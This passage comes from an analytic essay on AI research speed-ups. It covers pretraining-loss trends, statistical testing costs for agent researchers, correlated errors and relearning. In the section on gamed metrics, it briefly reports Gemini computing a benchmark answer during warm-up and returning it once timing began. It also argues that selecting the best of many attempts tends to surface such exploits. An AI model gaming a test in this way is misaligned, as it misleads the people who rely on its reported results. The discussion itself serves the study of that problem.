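How much any of this matters depends on *a*. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published new evidence on *a* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). Pachocki argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors of text, and that developers should compare their models by perplexity.

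The post gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the input is "I really like" and the next token is "chocolate". The loss on that token is 1.39 if the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 25%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%.

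OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity therefore rose from about 2% to about 14%. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

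The measurements have weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, and that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but doubts he is right. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been so flat before.

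Even a perfect measurement would not show that *a* equals 7, because a slope seven times as steep need not mean that methods change seven times as often. Loss has no natural unit. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues this by comparing loss to reaction time in people, which doesn't rise or fall in step with intelligence.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. The loss record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect pretraining loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So while loss was flat in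 the years before 2026, researchers were still replacing methods quickly outside pretraining.

Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks, show no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, which would change the indices without changing the loss. Two weeks earlier, some of the same researchers warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined an earlier speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Tips about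 one kind of work may therefore go out of date much faster than tips about another.

### A faster clock or a single jump

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more mundane explanation of the kink in the loss record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it succeeded around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, and the company could use compute it couldn't use before. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help test this explanation.

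A similar doubt applies to the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic and credited mostly to AI assistance. nostalgebraist's Shortform, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second speed-up on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original rate, but it isn't. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

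A jump makes as much stored knowledge outdated as a steady acceleration that brings the same total change. If one release brings two years' worth of change, half of a set of bets with a two-year half-life expire with it. But a jump is harder to plan for, because a developer who updates the store every six months may do so just before the jump. It also affects outsiders more than researchers inside the company, who could learn from the unreleased work as they did it.

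I would use an *a* of about 2 for planning and treat 7 as a stress test, though 7 could still turn out to be right. Pachocki thinks that a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027, and new training algorithms make old training tips obsolete.

### Compute that lags behind ideas

Unlike the rest of the durable layer so far, the advice to favour methods that scale may lose value as research speeds up, because it depends on growing compute. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A team that discovers the method at the smaller scale gets the larger gain only if its compute then grows. If AI labour speeds up research while compute stays nearly constant, the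 team gains only about 10%.

Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve AI software in an accelerating loop with almost no new hardware. Forecasters estimate the chances of this from past progress, and growing compute makes past progress look better than it would have been on fixed hardware. Davidson expects this bias to be small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with those of a few months earlier.

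In another of his invented examples, a 2026 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs matches what 2025 algorithms would achieve with 10^26, a gain of about 3.3 times. At the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOPs, the gain from the new algorithms is only 2.5 times. An AI researcher could make the same two comparisons to see how much of a method's value depends on future compute.

If compute stopped growing, the advice would move from the durable layer to the perishable one. If the advice had supplied a third of a durable share of 0.3, that share would drop to 0.2, and the value at ten times the speed would fall from 0.42 to 0.34.

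### The cost of a sound test

The heuristics of tuning methods equally and repeating runs depend on logic, so no amount of change makes them false, but they can become impractical. By the sample-size rule, detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes 32 runs, and this number doesn't fall when agents produce ideas more easily.

Suppose agents have compute for 3,200 runs. Five percent of their ideas improve the score by one standard deviation, and the rest do nothing. The agents could test ideas in three ways:

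| Procedure | Ideas tried | Good ideas kept | Useless ideas kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 runs for every idea | 100 | 4 | 2.4 |
| One run against one baseline run, keep any winner | 1,600 | 61 | 760 |
| One run against one baseline run, then 32 runs if the gap exceeds 1.2 standard deviations | 364 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

The careless procedure finds the most good ideas by far. If the 760 useless changes are harmless, a lab that only wants a better score should use it, and the principle of repeating runs is a hindrance. If each bad change instead lowers the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the agents keep about 717 of them, which cost about 72 standard deviations in total and more than cancel the gains. (Real effects would not add up so neatly.)

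The larger problem is that only 7% of the changes the agents kept are real improvements, compared with 79% under the two-stage procedure. An agent that stored its successes as lessons for later projects would store mostly false ones. Two-stage testing also finds more good ideas than giving every idea 32 runs, so a shortage of compute is a reason to divide it unevenly among ideas rather than to give up sound tests.

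### Gamed metrics and shared blind spots

More attempts also make it more likely that the best-scoring one exploited a fault in the scoring, as Gemini did when it computed an answer during the warm-up and returned it once timing began. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a flaw that lets it beat any honest method. A lab that keeps the best of 10 attempts will pick such an attempt about 1% of the time. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and nearly 100% with 10,000. A check that was good enough for a human team may therefore fail within a day of agent work.

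Loss could come under similar pressure. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica relays Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. The principle "don't trust a metric you have been optimising" should last, but the list of known flaws in a particular metric is perishable, and agents have to rebuild it each time the metric changes.

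Repeating a study helps less when copies of one model do it, because their errors tend to be correlated. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* judges reduces the error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies reduce the error about as much as two independent judges, and at 0.1, about as much as ten.

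Semenov et al. and Wen et al. reached different conclusions about whether Mars or Muon was the better optimizer, and the disagreement pointed to batch size as the cause. A thousand copies of one agent might all have chosen the same batch size and agreed on the wrong answer.

Human researchers also share blind spots. For years, many of them compared new optimizers with weak versions of AdamW. Developers can reduce the problem by using models from different companies and deliberately assigning different setups. If they don't, a faster field could base more decisions on the same mistake before anyone finds it.

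### Relearning the bets

The most hopeful reply is that bets don't need to last. If an AI researcher can replace them through experiments that take little time and compute, the only thing that has to last is a good way of learning.

The two-layer model supports this, because the value of taste depends on the speed of the field only through *a* × *t*. A researcher who updates every 18 days in a field moving ten times as fast is as well off as one who updates every six months at the old speed. That researcher's taste is worth 0.89 or 0.95 if the layers add and 0.84 if they multiply, so the choice between the two forms hardly matters any more. There is some evidence that relearning can be quick. In Continual AutoResearch, agents that began each task without history had almost caught up with the others by the deadline. Sourbut adds that copies of an AI system can share observations directly,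 so only one copy needs to run each experiment.

The cost of retesting depends on the size of the experiments. Suppose a researcher relies on 30 bets and retests each with 32 runs. Two rounds a year take 1,920 runs, while a round every 18 days takes about 19,200. At $10 a run, the faster schedule costs $192,000 a year, a small expense for a large developer. At $10,000 a run, it costs $192 million. The researcher could save a good deal by retesting only the bets whose conditions have changed or whose failure would be expensive.

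Some knowledge can't be gained this way on any budget a lab would accept. HybridNorm, for example, failed only at the larger size, so small experiments would have been misleading. Judgement about which projects are worth starting also develops slowly, and more thinking is a poor substitute for feedback. Sourbut suspects that the returns to extra reasoning about an experiment fall sharply until new results arrive.

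Relearning also makes the principles of comparison more important. An agent that replaces its bets every 18 days has no long record from which to correct its mistakes, and with the careless procedure 93% of its new bets would be noise. The faster it learned this way, the sooner it would replace sound knowledge with false beliefs.
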